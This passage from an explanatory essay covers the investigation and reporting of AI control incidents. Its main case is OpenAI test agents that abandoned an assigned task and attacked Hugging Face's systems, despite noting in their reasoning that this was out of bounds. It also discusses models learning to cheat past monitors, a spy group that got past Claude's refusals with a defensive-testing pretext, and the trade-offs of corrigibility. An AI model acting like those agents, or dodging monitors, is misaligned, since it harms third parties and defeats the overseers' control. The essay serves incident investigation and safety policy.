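- People should verify the key facts, and investigators should cross-check them with models from outside the family of the one they are investigating. Wijk and his colleagues had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.
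- Before restarting, a company should verify that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.
- If the incident happened during training, the company should avoid reinforcing the behavior or making it harder to detect. If it penalized only the cheating that its monitor caught, for instance, the model might learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.
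- A voluntary report should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions, not just list the systems it compromised.

This separation is recent. At its May workshop, NIST proposed one line of work on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction together. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents. Far more organizations use those guidelines than will ever train an advanced model.

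Excluding agents that obey an attacker also makes investigations awkward, because a company often can't know whether an attacker was involved until it has investigated. A sensible company would, from the start, keep the records needed to investigate either possibility.

### One attack in two reports

The table shows how the Hugging Face attack would look in an ordinary security report and in a control-incident report, using the published accounts.

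| Question | Security report | Control-incident report |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | An intruder used exposed credentials and software flaws to run commands on 41 server programs and copy four private code repositories | Agents in an OpenAI test left their task, pooled what they learned and attacked another company |
| When did it begin? | 11 July, when a specially made dataset caused Hugging Face's system to reveal its own credentials | 26 May at the latest, when OpenAI staff saw an agent reach the internet against the rules |
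| What were the agents told to do? | Not recorded | To retrieve a flag by using a given flaw, with any other route counting as failure |
| Did they know they were out of bounds? | Not recorded | Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task |
| Who was harmed, and how? | Hugging Face, with a list of affected systems, data and accounts | Recorded mainly as a measure of severity |
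| When is it over? | When Hugging Face has locked out the intruder, replaced the credentials and fixed the flaws | When OpenAI has checked similar agents and shown that its new controls work |

Hugging Face needs the security report to repair the damage, but the report is nearly useless as evidence about misalignment, because almost every line would also fit a criminal gang that had ordered its agents to break in. The control-incident report contains the agents' instructions and reasoning, which are needed to tell whether the agents were misaligned or following orders.

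It would also start 46 days earlier. A security team might reasonably have seen the May episode as a minor breach of network rules. A team looking for control incidents would have had to ask why an agent was breaking the rules, and might have stopped the tests before July.

The control-incident report also has gaps. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance calls for companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, but victims can't compel them to. Investigators can also mistake a guess about an agent's motive for a finding. Eurasia Review recommends that reports separate what an agent did from what researchers think it intended, so the fourth row should quote the agents' reasoning and leave interpretation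 to another part of the report.

Neither report would include the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, unless somebody asked for it.

### Root causes, audits and liability

In late July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators should first establish what the agents did, under what conditions, and whether they would have done something worse, then ask whether particular training runs caused the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR suggests quick, narrow investigations to give the public the basic facts while the longer ones continue.

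The August investigation by Wijk and colleagues answered much of the first question, but the second was outside its agreed scope. OpenAI has announced changes to its training, but outsiders can't yet judge whether those changes address the cause. A company that doesn't know the cause might fix the behavior it saw without fixing what produced it.

The framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) could help organize such an inquiry. It divides causes into those in the system, those in its surroundings and those in how the agent understood its task. For the July attack, these might be training that rewarded cheating, tasks with no legitimate solution, and the agent's mistaken belief that a scorer would read the transcripts. The framework also lists what developers should keep for investigators, including activity logs and details of the agent's tools.

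People disagree about who should investigate incidents. CyberScoop reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. OpenAI did hire one, CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Security firms are experienced at tracing what an intruder touched, but working out what a model learned in training requires different skills, so investigating a serious incident probably requires both kinds of expertise.

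Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and question staff, unlike an auditor who only checks security rules. However, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator, will pay for its work, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

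A company can be liable for poor containment even if no one establishes what the model was aiming at. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect courts to use the October practices as a benchmark for reasonable care, even though the document is expressly not legal guidance. Voluntary advice could then carry legal weight. The same lawyers advise companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal protections for the findings. This ordinary legal advice works against METR's proposal, because the records that best explain an agent's behavior are also the ones that someone suing the company would most want.

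### When obedience makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training agents to do what people tell them, the seemingly obvious remedy for agents that exceed their tasks, can also make catastrophic misuse more likely. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in virtually all mental abilities. An AGI with its own aims would have reason to gather power, because power is useful for almost any aim. If it instead faithfully served a group of people, that group would have the power and could use the system against everyone else.

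Protecting against misalignment would not conflict with protecting against misuse if an AGI served the interests of everyone it could affect, because it could not be turned against any of them. But developers train models on human ratings, which makes them useful and predictable, and someone with a harmful plan needs both qualities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a system with no such training would be extremely hard to misuse catastrophically. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can undo them.

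The conflict is clearest in corrigibility, which many safety researchers want AI systems to have. A corrigible system doesn't resist when people correct its aims. For example, an AI system might run a city's water supply and accept new aims from anyone logged in as its administrator. If it starts skipping tests for bacteria to save money, an engineer can log in and correct it. But if an extortionist steals the engineer's password and tells it to cut off water to the hospitals, it will accept that change too. A system that resisted changes to its aims would refuse the extortionist, but it would also keep the engineer from restoring the tests.

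Robustness means keeping a model's behavior stable on unusual or hostile inputs. It should defeat many of the tricks criminals use, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct way for it to cause a misuse catastrophe. But if a perfectly robust system had bad aims from the start, nobody could redirect it.

The known incidents include failures of both kinds. OpenAI's agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face if they had been more obedient, since their instructions ruled out that route to the flag. But the GTG-1002 spies relied on Claude's obedience after convincing it that they were testing defenses. Both cases involve systems much weaker than AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that their argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques, and that a sufficiently capable system that aimed to resist misuse would mostly succeed.

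They are more hopeful about measures outside the model, such as third-party risk assessments, clear liability, identity checks and less racing between companies. They expect these to reduce one danger without increasing the other, and often to reduce both. That seems right, but the benefit can be much larger for one danger than for the other, as it is with identity checks.

Some precautions also ease the conflict over corrigibility. If the water system accepted new aims only when three people approved them, one stolen password would not be enough to change its aims. The rule would not help if a government or a chief executive controlled all three people.
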